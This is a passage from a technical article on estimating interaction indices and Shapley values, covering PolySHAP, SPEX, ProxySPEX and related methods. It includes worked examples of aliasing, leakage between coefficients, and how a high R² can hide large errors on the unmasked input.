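| Task | Linear fit, random masks | Order two, random masks | Linear fit, paired masks | Order three, paired masks |
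|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, 8 features | 42 | 19 | 5.5 | 0.04 |
| Image classifier, 9 patches | 93 | 34 | 33 | 27 |
| Film reviews, 14 words | 150 | 53 | 100 | 75 |
| Real estate, 15 features | 270 | 27 | 52 | 0.027 |

Pairing improved the linear fit in every row, but on the film reviews and the real estate data, the paired linear fit still had about twice the error of the second-order fit with unpaired masks. We would expect this ratio if triples make up most of what remains, because the unpaired second-order fit has an error variance of about $E_{\text{odd}}/m$. The two smaller tasks do not follow the rule, perhaps because a sample can cover much of their 256 or 512 masks.

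The last column shows that third-order terms removed nearly all the remaining error for the random forests, which predicted the house prices and the real estate data. They removed only about a quarter of it or less for the image and language models, which are neural networks.

Fumagalli and colleagues tested a fractional factorial design for Shapley values that treats all interactions of order five and above as zero. On a tree model with 30 features, its error was about 50 times smaller than that of a linear fit to paired random masks, but on film reviews it was about 20 times larger. The omitted interactions are a plausible reason for this difference. Fumagalli and colleagues estimated the energy at each order and found that these interactions are largely negligible in the tree models but not in the neural networks. A designed set of masks is very efficient when its assumption holds, but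 otherwise the omitted terms enter the scores at full strength, as in the even-mask example.

Their estimator, OddSHAP, uses paired random masks and fits only Fourier terms of odd order, choosing the important ones with a tree model. With 10,000 masks and about 1,000 terms, its error was at least six times smaller than that of a linear fit. Adding many more terms increased the error again.

### How many orders to fit

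Moving a term from $Z$ to $X$ reduces the omitted energy but uses up one of the $m - p$ spare masks. One *PolySHAP* task is to explain an image classifier with 14 image regions from 1,590 masks. A third-order fit has 469 coefficients and leaves 1,121 spare masks, while a fourth-order fit has 1,470 coefficients and leaves 120. With unpaired masks, adding the fourth-order terms raised the mean squared error from 13 to 61 millionths, even though the larger fit omits less.

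Pelegrina, Kolpaczki and Hüllermeier (2026), in *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games*, found a similar trade-off with SVAkADD, which also fits a function with interactions up to order $k$. Its coefficients are the values of the older Shapley interaction index, so the Shapley values can be read directly from the fit. They prove that for $k$ up to three, the fit returns the exact Shapley values once it includes every mask. *PolySHAP* proves the same for all $k$ for a closely related method. Neither result gives the size of the error when the fit leaves out some masks, and Pelegrina and colleagues say explicitly that theirs does not apply during sampling.

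They tested fits of orders one to four on six datasets with 9 to 14 features. The first- and second-order fits converged slowly, which they attribute to interactions these fits cannot represent. Order three was the best compromise. The third-order fit beat KernelSHAP on four datasets once it had enough masks, but KernelSHAP did better on the other two until the sample became large.

To choose $k$, Pelegrina and colleagues suggest fitting several orders to the same masks and stopping where the fit no longer improves much. This is risky because adding terms never worsens the fit to the sampled masks, even when it makes the estimates worse. In the image example, the fourth-order fit must have matched the 1,590 outputs at least as well as the third-order one.

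### What an ℓ1 penalty changes

Ordinary least squares needs at least as many masks as coefficients. An *ℓ1 penalty* removes this limit by adding a multiple of $\sum_T |\beta_T|$ to the squared error, which favours solutions in which many coefficients are zero. The regression can then include thousands of candidate interactions that it would otherwise have to omit.

An L1 penalty cannot separate terms with identical columns. On the even masks, the coefficients of feature 1 and the triple {2,3,4} must add up to 0.4. The true split of 0.1 and 0.3 has a penalty of 0.4, but so does every other nonnegative split, including 0.4 and 0. If the true coefficients were 0.1 and −0.3, their sum would be −0.2. A single coefficient of −0.2 gives the same sum at half the penalty, so minimizing the penalty would rule out the true coefficients.

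With random masks, the two columns agree on about half of the masks and differ on the rest. *A fresh look at effect aliasing and interactions* (2017) describes this distinction between full and partial aliasing in designed experiments. When the aliasing is partial, the analysis can recover some interactions from the existing runs, although statisticians since Finney had assumed that only additional runs could separate aliased effects. One method is to fit the coefficients with an ℓ1 penalty, which favors a small set of terms that explains all the outputs together. This can work if few coefficients are large and the columns are different enough.

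The penalty also introduces error by shrinking the coefficients it keeps. When the columns do not overlap, it moves each of these coefficients towards zero by the same amount. The guarantee that a fit over all masks gives exact Shapley values, whichever terms it includes, no longer applies. *PolySHAP* notes that an earlier regularised fit in the Möbius basis converges to the Shapley values only if it includes all higher-order interactions.

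Interactions missing from the list of candidates still affect the fitted coefficients through $A$, as they do without a penalty. Interactions on the list that the penalty wrongly sets to zero also do, because the remaining coefficients then have to account for their effect.

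## How does sparse recovery mix coefficients, and when does the mixing go unnoticed?

A penalised regression still needs a list of candidate interactions, and 100 features form about 79 million groups of up to five. SPEX needs no list because it assumes that only a few Fourier coefficients are large and chooses its masks so that these can be identified from the outputs. But every number it works with is a sum of many coefficients, so it has to detect when a single one dominates.

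### Masks that sort interactions into bins

Write each mask and each group as a string of $n$ bits, with a 1 for every feature it contains. SPEX draws a random matrix $M$ of zeros and ones with $b$ rows and $n$ columns. It runs the model on the $2^b$ masks that result from adding rows of $M$ modulo 2, and takes the Fourier transform of the outputs. This gives $2^b$ numbers

$$U(j) = \sum_{k:\, Mk = j} F(k),$$

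where $Mk$ is also computed modulo 2. Each $j$ labels a *bin*, and the formula adds up the coefficients of all groups in that bin.

Take four features and let $M$ have the rows 1010 and 0111. The masks keep no features, {1,3}, {2,3,4} or {1,2,4}, and the 16 groups fall into four bins:

| Bin $j$ | Groups |
|---|---|
| 00 | no features, {2,4}, {1,2,3}, {1,3,4} |
| 10 | {1}, {1,2,4}, {2,3}, {3,4} |
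| 01 | {2}, {4}, {1,3}, {1,2,3,4} |
| 11 | {3}, {1,2}, {1,4}, {2,3,4} |

Each of these four masks keeps either both or neither of features 2 and 4, so the parity functions of {1} and {1,2,4} agree on all of them. The two functions are completely aliased, as with the even masks earlier.

Suppose $F(\{1\}) = 1$, $F(\{1,2,4\}) = 0.2$ and all other coefficients are zero. Bin 10 then reads 1.2 and the other bins read 0.

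### Shifts that identify the group

To find out which group is behind the 1.2, SPEX runs the same masks again with certain features flipped, so that kept features become masked and masked features become kept. If $p$ is the set of flipped features, the bin reads

$$U_p(j) = \sum_{k:\, Mk = j} (-1)^{|p \cap k|} F(k).$$

A coefficient changes sign when its group contains an odd number of the flipped features. Flipping one feature at a time gives:

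| Feature flipped | From {1} | From {1,2,4} | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | +0.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.2 | −1.2 |
| 2 | +1 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | +1 | +0.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | +1 | −0.2 | 0.8 |

Only flipping feature 1 changes the sign of the reading, so the signs decode to {1}. SPEX then undoes the sign changes expected for {1} and averages the readings:

$$\frac{1.2 + 1.2 + 0.8 + 1.2 + 0.8}{5} = 1.04.$$

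The extra 0.04 has leaked in from {1,2,4}. In general, the estimate for a group $k^*$ is

$$\hat F(k^*) = F(k^*) + \sum_{k \ne k^* \text{ in the bin}} w_k\, F(k),$$

where $w_k$ is the average product of the two groups' sign patterns. The patterns of {1} and {1,2,4} agree on three readings and disagree on two, so the weight is 1/5.

This example is too small to save any model runs, since the shifts cover all 16 masks. The leak arises only because flipping feature 1 produces the same four masks as flipping feature 3, so those masks count twice.

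For long inputs, one shift per feature would be too many. SPEX instead takes its shifts from a *BCH code*, a type of error-correcting code. Each shift flips many features at once, and the decoder works out the group from the pattern of signs, even if some of the signs are wrong. With the settings of Kang and colleagues, an input of 93 to 215 features needs 40 shifts. They use $b = 8$, which gives 256 bins, and repeat the procedure with $C = 3$ random matrices. With the unshifted masks included, this takes $3 \times 256 \times 41 = 31{,}488$ model runs.

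The three matrices sort the groups differently, so two groups that share a bin under one matrix will probably fall in different bins under another. Once SPEX has decoded a group in one bin, it subtracts the estimated coefficient from that group's bins under all three matrices and tries to decode those bins again. This procedure is called *message passing*.

In reviews of 64 to 127 words, SPEX found 118 terms on average. If they fall into the 256 bins at random, each has a 63% chance of being alone in its bin under any one matrix and about a 5% chance of sharing a bin under all three. Subtraction can resolve many of the remaining cases.

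### When a second term is nearly as large

SPEX accepts a decoded group only if the group belongs to the bin and the correlation between its sign pattern and the readings is above 0.9. The next table shows this correlation, computed as a cosine, as the smaller coefficient in the example increases.

| $F(\{1,2,4\})$ | Readings | Estimate for {1} | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2, −1.2, 0.8, 1.2, 0.8 | 1.04 | 0.98 |
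| 0.5 | 1.5, −1.5, 0.5, 1.5, 0.5 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| 0.9 | 1.9, −1.9, 0.1, 1.9, 0.1 | 1.18 | 0.80 |

At 0.9 the signs still decode to {1}, but SPEX rejects the bin because the correlation is too low. The signs also change easily at 0.9. If {2,3} has a coefficient of 0.15, the reading for feature 2 falls to −0.05 and the signs decode to {1,2}, a pair with no effect in this function. SPEX rejects this result too, because {1,2} belongs to bin 11.

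A collision between two large terms therefore tends to get noticed, while a second term half the size of the first goes unnoticed. In this example, however, later rounds gradually correct the error. Subtracting 1.04 for {1} leaves readings of 0.16, −0.16, −0.24, 0.16 and −0.24, which decode to {1,2,4} with a coefficient of 0.192. Subtracting that term too leaves a remainder that decodes to {1} again, which lowers the estimate for {1} to 1.002. Further rounds bring both estimates closer to their true values.

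The lasting leakage comes from terms that SPEX never identifies. Aligning and averaging the 41 readings of a bin gives the simple estimate from the previous section, which is the average of the output times the group's parity function over all $256 \times 41 = 10{,}496$ masks. If the shifts behave roughly like random ones, the expected squared error is the omitted energy divided by 10,496. Suppose the total variance is 1, SPEX omits 20% of it, and 118 terms share the rest. A typical coefficient is then $\sqrt{0.8/118} \approx 0.08$ and the typical leak is $\sqrt{0.2/10{,}496} \approx 0.004$. This leak is negligible for the large terms but not for the smallest.

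Structured masks thus mix in about as much omitted energy on average as the same number of random masks, but they let SPEX find the large terms without testing every group.

The correlation can also be perfect for a group that has no effect. If {1}, {1,2,4} and {2,3} have coefficients of 1/2 and {3,4} has a coefficient of −1/2, the five readings are 1, −1, −1, 1 and 1, the same as {1,2} would produce with a coefficient of 1. Only the bin check detects the error. *Certificate-Governed CRT Sparse FFT* (2026) constructs similar cases for a different sparse Fourier transform, where several colliding terms pass a one-term test exactly and yield a frequency that the signal does not contain.

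Such cases should rarely arise by accident in SPEX. For 93 to 215 features, only about one random sign pattern in 125 decodes to any group, and a wrong group has roughly a 1 in 256 chance of belonging to the right bin. SPEX also retries decoding with its least certain signs changed, which makes a random pattern somewhat more likely to decode to a group.

### Interactions of more than five features

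The setting $t = 5$ is the number of errors that the BCH code can correct. Kang and colleagues prove that SPEX's decoding succeeds if the number of features in the group plus the number of wrong signs is at most $t$. Decoding is therefore guaranteed for a group of three with up to two wrong signs and for a group of five with none, but not for a group of six, even with perfect readings. They chose this limit because they found that most large terms have fewer than five features.

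SPEX will usually fail to decode a large six-feature term under all three matrices. It then never subtracts the term, which leaks into the estimates of other groups in its bins and can prevent SPEX from decoding them there. Raising $t$ would help, but the number of shifts grows roughly in proportion to $t$.

This limit applies to Fourier terms. A pure interaction of six features has 64 Fourier coefficients of size 1/64, and only one of them belongs to the full group. Suppose SPEX recovers the other 63 perfectly. Its surrogate is then off by just 1/64 on every mask. But an explanation in terms of pure interactions requires the conversion

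$$a(S) = (-2)^{|S|} \sum_{T \supseteq S} F(T).$$

For each subset of five features, the sum should contain −1/64 and +1/64, which cancel. Without the six-feature term, only −1/64 remains, and the conversion turns it into $-32 \times (-1/64) = 1/2$. The explanation contains six five-way interactions of 1/2 that the model does not have.

The same factor applies to leakage, so an error of 0.004 in the Fourier coefficient of a five-feature group changes its Möbius coefficient by 0.128. Kang and colleagues describe the conversion as straightforward, and it is exact for the surrogate, but it magnifies the surrogate's errors, most of all in the high-order scores.

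### Bins in the Möbius basis

The method in *Learning to Understand* sorts Möbius coefficients into bins directly. Take four features again, always keep 2 and 4, and vary only 1 and 3. The effect of adding feature 1 when feature 3 is absent is then

$$a(\{1\}) + a(\{1,2\}) + a(\{1,4\}) + a(\{1,2,4\}).$$

To identify the group, the method repeats the calculation, masking one more feature each time. Masking a feature removes every group that contains it, so if the bin holds a single group, each new reading is either unchanged or zero. If the bin instead holds two groups, with $a(\{1\}) = 1$ and $a(\{1,2,4\}) = 0.2$, the total is 1.2, and masking feature 2 lowers it to 1.0. Because this is neither 1.2 nor zero, the test detects the second term, however small it is.

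Kang and colleagues state that the test always classifies a bin correctly if it uses one such reading per feature. This requires that coefficients do not cancel, which may not hold when features are redundant. Suppose feature 1 adds 1 to the output, and another 0.5 if feature 2 or feature 4 is also present. The coefficients in the bin are then 1, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, which sum to 1.5. Masking only feature 2 or only feature 4 does not change this total, because the other is still present. The test therefore returns {1} as the only term, with a coefficient of 1.5 instead of 1. Two passages of a prompt that state the same fact could plausibly act like features 2 and 4. Masks that also vary feature 2 or 4 would separate some of the groups.

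For trained models, the bigger difficulty is that many coefficients are small but not zero. *SPEX* reports that the Möbius method fails in practice because its non-orthogonal basis amplifies noise. With $b = 8$, independent errors of size $\sigma$ in the outputs can grow to $16\sigma$ in a bin reading, whereas the Fourier version shrinks them to $\sigma/16$.

*Learning to Understand* includes a version proven robust to noise, but the proof assumes noise of a fixed size in each bin reading, so it does not cover this growth. The proof also assumes that interactions are located at random, but Kang and colleagues concede that in a film review the words of a strong pair are likely to reappear in important triples.

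### Subtracting terms already found

The adaptive method that Erginbas and colleagues published in February 2026 chooses each mask based on earlier outputs. We can illustrate this with a simplified version that tests one feature at a time on $v = x_1 + 0.2\,x_1x_2x_4$.

1. With all features kept, the output is 1.2, the sum of all coefficients.
2. With feature 2 masked, the output is 1.0. Groups without feature 2 therefore add up to 1.0 and groups with it to 0.2.
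3. Three more masks trace the 1.0 to {1}.
4. To split the remaining 0.2, the method masks feature 4. The output is 1.0, but {1} accounts for all of it. Subtracting this known term leaves 0, so the 0.2 belongs to groups that contain both 2 and 4.
5. Two more masks trace it to {1,2,4}.

The method recovers both coefficients exactly in eight runs. No coefficient leaks into another, because every coefficient the method subtracts is exact. With $s$ nonzero coefficients of order at most $d$, the full method needs on the order of $sd\log(n/d)$ runs. It must do these runs one after another, whereas SPEX can run all its masks in parallel.

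The result depends on the limit $d$, which the user has to supply. The search stops as soon as only one group of at most $d$ features fits the test results, and it assigns the whole bin sum to that group. If the user sets $d = 1$ in the example, the outcome depends on the feature tested first:

| Feature tested first | Recovered function |
|---|---|
| 1 | $1.2\,x_1$ |
| 2 | $x_1 + 0.2\,x_2$ |
| 4 | $x_1 + 0.2\,x_4$ |

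All three match the output on the unmasked input. This is aliasing, because the shares don't follow from any index. Which feature receives the three-way interaction depends only on the order of the tests.

Erginbas and colleagues also assume exact outputs and coefficients that do not cancel, because the method discards every bin whose coefficients sum to zero. They tested it on networks of logic gates and metabolic reactions, where most coefficients are exactly zero. A neural network's output usually has small coefficients almost everywhere, so few bins would sum to exactly zero and be discarded. Treating small sums as zero would avoid this, but the errors would carry over into later subtractions. Erginbas and colleagues leave robustness to noise as an open question.

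### ProxySPEX

SPEX's tens of thousands of runs are expensive for a large model. ProxySPEX reaches similar accuracy with about a tenth as many by first fitting a cheaper model to the outputs. It has four steps:

1. Run the original model on random masks.
2. Fit *gradient boosted trees* to the outputs. These are many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the ones before it.
3. Compute the Fourier coefficients of the trees and keep the largest, typically about 200.
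4. Optionally, refit these coefficients to the original outputs by regression if cross-validation shows an improvement.

The third step is exact and works from the leaves of each tree upwards. Where a tree splits on feature $i$, each group's new coefficient is half the sum of its coefficients in the two branches, and the coefficient of the same group with $i$ added is half their difference. For example, a tree might split on feature 1 and then, if feature 1 is present, on feature 2, and return 1 only when both are present. The lower split has coefficients of 1/2 for the empty group and −1/2 for {2}. Combining it with the other branch, which always returns 0, gives 1/4 for the empty group, −1/4 for each single feature and 1/4 for the pair, as in the formula for $x_1x_2$.

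A group can get a nonzero coefficient only if all its features appear on one path through a tree. Trees of depth three therefore cannot represent any interaction of four or more features, however many trees there are. ProxySPEX uses cross-validation to choose a maximum depth of three, five or unlimited.

The extracted coefficients describe the trees, and Thies and colleagues point out that they may differ from the original model's coefficients. Tracing the difference to particular omitted interactions is harder than in a regression, because the trees' splits depend on the outputs and there is therefore no alias matrix that can be computed from the masks alone. In the optional refit, the usual alias matrix applies to the terms that ProxySPEX kept. But the refit uses the same outputs that made those terms look important, so it may not remove an error that led ProxySPEX to choose a wrong term.

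### The evidence for hierarchy

ProxySPEX relies on interactions being *hierarchical*, meaning that a large coefficient for a group comes with large coefficients for its subsets. Butler and colleagues measured this with the *direct subset rate*. For each of the $k$ largest coefficients, they took the groups formed by removing a single feature from its group and computed the share whose coefficients were also among the $k$ largest. The rate is the average of these shares. If the four largest coefficients belong to the empty group, {1}, {2} and {1,3}, the first three groups each have a share of 1. The group {1,3} has a share of 1/2 because {1} is on the list and {3} is not. The rate is therefore 7/8.

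On 20 film reviews and 20 images with captions, the rate was above 80% for every $k$ tested. In nearly all cases, one could also build up the group one feature at a time with every intermediate group on the list. The share of groups with all their subsets on the list was lower and fell as $k$ grew.

This supports using trees on these two tasks, but a high direct subset rate is easy to reach at low orders. A single feature counts as 1 whenever the empty group is on the list. If all single features are on the list too, every pair counts as 1, whichever pairs the model uses. A high rate is therefore weak evidence about larger interactions unless many of them are among the $k$ largest.

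Butler and colleagues also computed the rate from coefficients that SPEX recovered, using enough masks for SPEX to reproduce over 90% of the variance. The rate excludes interactions in the remaining variance, including those with more than five features that SPEX could not decode. Butler and colleagues did not report the rate for HotpotQA or for DROP, another question-answering task in their experiments.

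Whether an interaction looks hierarchical also depends on the basis. Like the triple in the first section, a pure interaction of five features is perfectly hierarchical in the Fourier basis but has no lower-order parts in the Möbius basis. The same problem occurs in regression. *Univariate-Guided Interaction Modeling* (2025) repeats a classical argument that adding a constant to one variable can create a main effect without changing the fitted function. Switching between 0/1 and ±1 for absent and present features does the same. The measured hierarchy therefore shows that single features carry a signal that a tree can find, but not that the smaller groups have effects of their own.

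### Interactions without lower-order parts

A decision tree normally grows greedily, splitting at each step on the feature that most reduces the error by itself. Suppose that in a variant of "never fails", the output is 0.9 with both words or neither, and −0.6 with only one. The Fourier coefficient of the pair is 0.75 and those of the single words are zero. Splitting on either word leaves an average of 0.15 on both sides, so neither split reduces the error. A second split, on the other word, would capture the interaction, but the greedy rule gives no reason to make the first.

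Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*, made this argument precise by showing that greedy trees need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of features unless the function's Fourier terms can be listed so that each adds at most one new feature. The function $\chi_1 + \chi_2 + \chi_1\chi_2\chi_3$ meets this condition even though it has no pairwise terms, but a single parity function of two or more features does not. When the condition holds, the number of samples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, except for special choices of coefficients. The exponential growth comes from the greedy rule, since a search over all possible trees would need few samples even when the condition fails.

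Weak lower-order terms help only a little. For $\alpha\chi_1 + \chi_2 + \chi_1\chi_2\chi_3$, Tan and colleagues show that a greedy tree needs at least on the order of $1/\alpha^2$ samples, so halving $\alpha$ quadruples this minimum. Their results cover single trees and random forests. Boosted trees usually choose splits by the same kind of rule, so they probably have similar trouble.

Simulations by Butler and colleagues are consistent with this. When they built a function from ten random groups of five features and all their subsets, boosted trees clearly outperformed a linear fit, a random forest and a small neural network. When they kept only the ten five-feature terms, the boosted trees did poorly. An interaction that the trees miss still affects the outputs, and splits that happen to fit its effect can produce coefficients for unrelated groups.

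SPEX could recover the "never fails" pair without relying on the single words. It needs only a bin in which the pair dominates, and the pair's coefficient of 0.75 makes that likely. But for a 300-word review, SPEX takes 35,328 model runs at its standard settings, while Butler and colleagues ran ProxySPEX with about 4,900 to 19,700.

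## How can an explanation fit well on average and mislead about one input?

Butler and colleagues show that ProxySPEX matches SPEX on faithfulness, or R², which measures the fit over random masks. An explanation can have an R² close to 1 and still be far off on the unmasked input.

### What R² averages over

For a single input, Kang and colleagues define

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_{S} \big(v(S) - g(S)\big)^2}{\sum_{S} \big(v(S) - \bar v\big)^2},$$

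where $\bar v$ is the average output over all masks. A perfect surrogate gets 1, and a surrogate that always predicts $\bar v$ gets 0. There is no lower limit. Kang and colleagues estimate R² from 10,000 random masks per input, and Butler and colleagues from 1,000. Both then average the results over the inputs in a dataset. A published figure is therefore an average over the masks of each input and then over inputs.

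An average over inputs can hide failures. Each length group of film reviews in *SPEX* contains 20 reviews, so an average R² of 0.9 could come from 18 perfect explanations and two with an R² of 0. A few very bad explanations can also make the average very low, because R² has no lower limit. On reviews of 16 to 31 words, second-order Shapley-Taylor explanations averaged 0.46 and third-order ones averaged −710.85. A single review with an R² of about −14,000 could produce the third-order average.

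The average over masks matters more here. With 1,000 features, a random mask keeps about 500 of them, with a standard deviation of about 16. Nearly all of 10,000 test masks keep between 440 and 560, and a given mask has about a one in seven billion chance of keeping even 600. The test masks are therefore all far from the unmasked input, which keeps all 1,000. If every feature adds the same amount to the output, the unmasked output is about 32 standard deviations above the average output over the masks.

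The masks used to build the explanation can also leave out the unmasked input. SPEX's design always includes the fully masked input, but it includes the unmasked one only by chance.

### Ten features and one large interaction

Suppose each of ten features adds 1 to the output, and having all ten present adds another 10:

$$v(S) = |S| + 10 \cdot \mathbf{1}[S = N].$$

The output is 20 on the unmasked input and 9 when any one feature is masked.

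Over random masks, the additive part has a variance of 2.5. The interaction is active on only one mask in 1,024, so its variance is 0.098. The two parts are slightly correlated, which adds another 0.098 and brings the total variance to 2.695. The interaction therefore contributes very little of the variance, even though it supplies half of the unmasked output.

The best order-two fit over equally weighted masks is Faith-Banzhaf. It drops the 968 Fourier terms of order three and above, each of which has a size of 10/1024. Their squares add up to 0.092, so

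$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{0.092}{2.695} \approx 0.97.$$

On the unmasked input, this surrogate predicts 10.5 instead of 20. On each of the other 1,023 masks, it is within 0.36 of the true value. The unmasked input accounts for about 95% of the total squared error, and a test sample that left it out would give an R² of 0.998.

The closed forms from the earlier sections give the scores of the other indices. The last row contains exact Shapley values.

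| Explanation | Each feature | Each pair | Prediction, all ten (true: 20) | Prediction, nine (true: 9) | Prediction, five (true: 5) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faith-Banzhaf, order 2 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 5.0 | 0.97 |
| Faith-Shap, order 2 | −0.45 | 0.55 | 20 | 15.5 | 3.2 | −0.7 |
| Shapley-Taylor, order 2 | 1 | 0.22 | 20 | 17 | 7.2 | −2.3 |
| Shapley values | 2 | no score | 20 | 18 | 10 | −9.2 |

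All four explanations underestimate how much the output falls when one feature is removed from the unmasked input. The true fall is 11. Faith-Shap predicts 4.5, Shapley-Taylor 3, the Shapley values 2, and Faith-Banzhaf, which has by far the best R², 1.2.

With more features, a surrogate can have a higher R² and a larger error on one input. If 20 features add 1 each and all of them together add another 20, the order-two Faith-Banzhaf surrogate has an R² of 0.9999, but when all 20 features are present it predicts about 20 and the true output is 40.

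### Why small omitted terms add up

On the unmasked input, the parity function of a group $T$ equals $(-1)^{|T|}$. The ten-way interaction's Fourier coefficient for $T$ is $10 \cdot (-1)^{|T|}/1024$. The two signs cancel when multiplied, so each omitted term contributes $+10/1024$, and the 968 omitted terms add up to 9.45.

On any other mask, the omitted terms have mixed signs. When one feature is missing, the term for every group that contains it changes sign, so 502 of the omitted terms are negative and 466 are positive, and they add up to only −0.35.

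In general, if the included coefficients are exact, the error on any mask satisfies

$$|v(S) - g(S)| \;\le\; \sum_{T\ \text{omitted}} |F(T)|.$$

The error reaches this bound on a mask where all the omitted terms have the same sign, as they do here on the unmasked input. R² depends on the sum of the squared coefficients instead, and many small numbers can have a large sum but a tiny sum of squares. For $M$ omitted terms, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

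$$\sum_{T\ \text{omitted}} |F(T)| \;\le\; \sqrt{M \sum_{T\ \text{omitted}} F(T)^2}.$$

The error on a single mask can therefore be up to $\sqrt{M}$ times the root-mean-square error. In the example, the root-mean-square error is 0.30 and $\sqrt{968}$ is about 31, which gives the full 9.45.

If a surrogate omits a single Fourier term, its error has the same size on every mask, and R² and the variance together determine that size exactly. With a thousand features, the surrogate could omit a huge number of small terms, and R² then puts no useful limit on the error for any one mask. The error bound is also hard to apply because it requires the coefficients that the explanation left out.

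Errors in the included coefficients can add up in the same way. In the earlier SPEX calculation, the 118 recovered terms had a typical leak of 0.004 each, in units where the output has a standard deviation of 1. If all the leaks had the same sign on the unmasked input, they would shift the prediction by about half a standard deviation.

How much of an interaction goes missing depends on its size. This table shows a pure interaction and its order-two Faith-Banzhaf surrogate:

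| Features in the interaction | Share of masks on which it is active | Share missing from the prediction for the unmasked input |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/8 | 13% |
| 5 | 1/32 | 50% |
| 8 | 1/256 | 86% |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 95% |

When an answer depends on three sentences, the loss is modest and random masks test the interaction often. If a large interaction were the only thing the model computed, a low R² would also reveal the problem; for the ten-way interaction alone, R² would be 0.05. An explanation can have a high R² and still mislead about one input when the model combines a large but rarely active interaction with simpler effects that supply most of the variance.

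The same can happen without an all-or-nothing interaction. Suppose a sentiment score rises by 1 for each positive word until five are present and then stays at 5. If the input has ten such words, masking one doesn't change the score. The order-two Faith-Banzhaf surrogate has an R² of 0.96, but it predicts 3.8 for the unmasked input and 4.5 with one word masked. A reader would conclude that each word lowers the score by 0.7. Such saturation seems more likely in a real model than a bonus for having all ten features.

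### Efficiency or a good fit elsewhere

Faith-Shap, Shapley-Taylor and the Shapley values all predict 20 on the unmasked input because they satisfy efficiency. Tsai and colleagues prove that a fitted index satisfies efficiency only if the fit puts infinite weight on the empty and full masks.

This requirement greatly lowers the best possible fit in the ten-feature example. Among all order-two surrogates, the best R² is 0.97. If the surrogate must be exact on the unmasked input, the best R² falls to 0.37. If it must also be exact on the fully masked input, as Faith-Shap and Shapley-Taylor are, the best R² is −0.09, slightly worse than predicting the average output every time. A different efficient order-two index could improve on Faith-Shap's R² of −0.7, but none could reach zero.

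*Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2022) states this conflict as a general theorem. The SPEX and ProxySPEX papers both cite it for their definition of faithfulness. It calls an explanation *efficient* on a mask if the explanation matches the model's output there, and a method *consistent* if it gives the same explanatory function for every mask.

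In their example, a medical system recommends 4 units of insulin and explains this with weights of 1, 1 and 2 for three test results, A, B and C. The doctor asks what the system would recommend if C were negative. Removing C's weight leaves 2 units, but the system recommends 3 and now gives A and B a weight of 1.5 each. The weights in each explanation sum to the recommended dose, but those in the first give the wrong dose when C is negative.

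Under the theorem, no method can always be interpretable, efficient and consistent. If one readable function matched the model on every mask, it would be the same function as the model, which by assumption is not readable. In the ten-feature example, the rule "each feature adds 2" is exact on the unmasked input, and "each feature adds 1" is exact on all other masks. Using both rules eliminates the error but makes the method inconsistent.

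Zhang and colleagues also prove a quantitative version. If we divide the masks into groups and give each group its own explanation, the errors within the groups plus the distances between the explanations and their average add up to at least the error of the best single explanation. This follows from the triangle inequality. In the ten-feature example, the lower limit for order-two explanations is 0.30, the root-mean-square error of Faith-Banzhaf. This limit is an average over masks, so it does not reveal an error of 9.45 on one of them.

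When consistency matters more, Zhang and colleagues propose replacing efficiency with a weaker requirement. They call an explanation *truthful* if every term it is allowed to contain is exactly right, even if it omits others. Order-two Faith-Banzhaf meets this definition in the Fourier basis. It correctly describes average effects over random masks, but using it to predict the effect of removing a feature from the unmasked input gives 1.2 instead of 11.

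The paper's own method, Harmonica, fits Fourier terms to random masks with an ℓ1 penalty. The paper compares methods by the sum of squared errors in all Fourier coefficients up to order three. On film reviews divided into sentences, this sum was 0.17 for third-order Harmonica, 7.0 for Shapley-Taylor and 15.5 for Faith-Shap. On images divided into 16 regions, it was 0.47 for Shapley-Taylor and 0.43 for Faith-Shap, both lower than second-order Harmonica's 0.66. So how much accuracy an efficient index loses depends heavily on the task.

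Zhang and colleagues measured the error over all masks and also in neighbourhoods of the original input, where they limited how many words or image regions a mask could remove. On the images, Harmonica beat every baseline when the limit was more than one region, but not when it was one. A version fitted only to nearby masks was more accurate close to the original input but had high errors further away.

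One can also gradually shift the average towards the unmasked input. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, define faithfulness over masks that keep each feature with probability $p$. At $p = 0.5$, the best fit is Faith-Banzhaf. A higher $p$ favours masked inputs that are closer to ordinary ones.

In the ten-feature example, the order-two fit includes a share of the interaction on the unmasked input equal to the probability that a random mask removes at most two features, which is 5% at $p = 0.5$ and 93% at $p = 0.9$. Raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore improves the prediction for the unmasked input from 10.5 to 19.3, and the predicted fall from removing one feature from 1.2 to 8.7. However, the surrogate fitted at $p = 0.9$ is useful only near the original input. It predicts 18.6 with five features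 present, where the truth is 5, and about 126 with none present, where the truth is 0.

Errors in a surrogate carry over to the Shapley values computed from it. These values add up to $g(N) - g(\emptyset)$, which is 10.2 for the Faith-Banzhaf surrogate in the example, while the model's total is 20. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026), which computes Shapley values from a trained surrogate, therefore reports this difference, the *efficiency gap*, separately from R². In synthetic games with ten players and interactions among up to three of them, *SurrogateSHAP* (2026) found that its scores satisfied efficiency more consistently than those from ProxySPEX.

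### Results on language models

In early 2025, Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on DistilBERT, a small classifier, with film reviews, and on Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) with the question-answering tasks HotpotQA and DROP. The table gives the average R² for some of their length groups. The first-order fit is the Banzhaf value, estimated by regression.

| Task and input length | SPEX | First-order fit | SHAP |
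|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Film reviews, 256–511 words | 0.76 | 0.62 | −6.77 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| DROP, 128–255 words | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.44 | −5.29 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | −1.09 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

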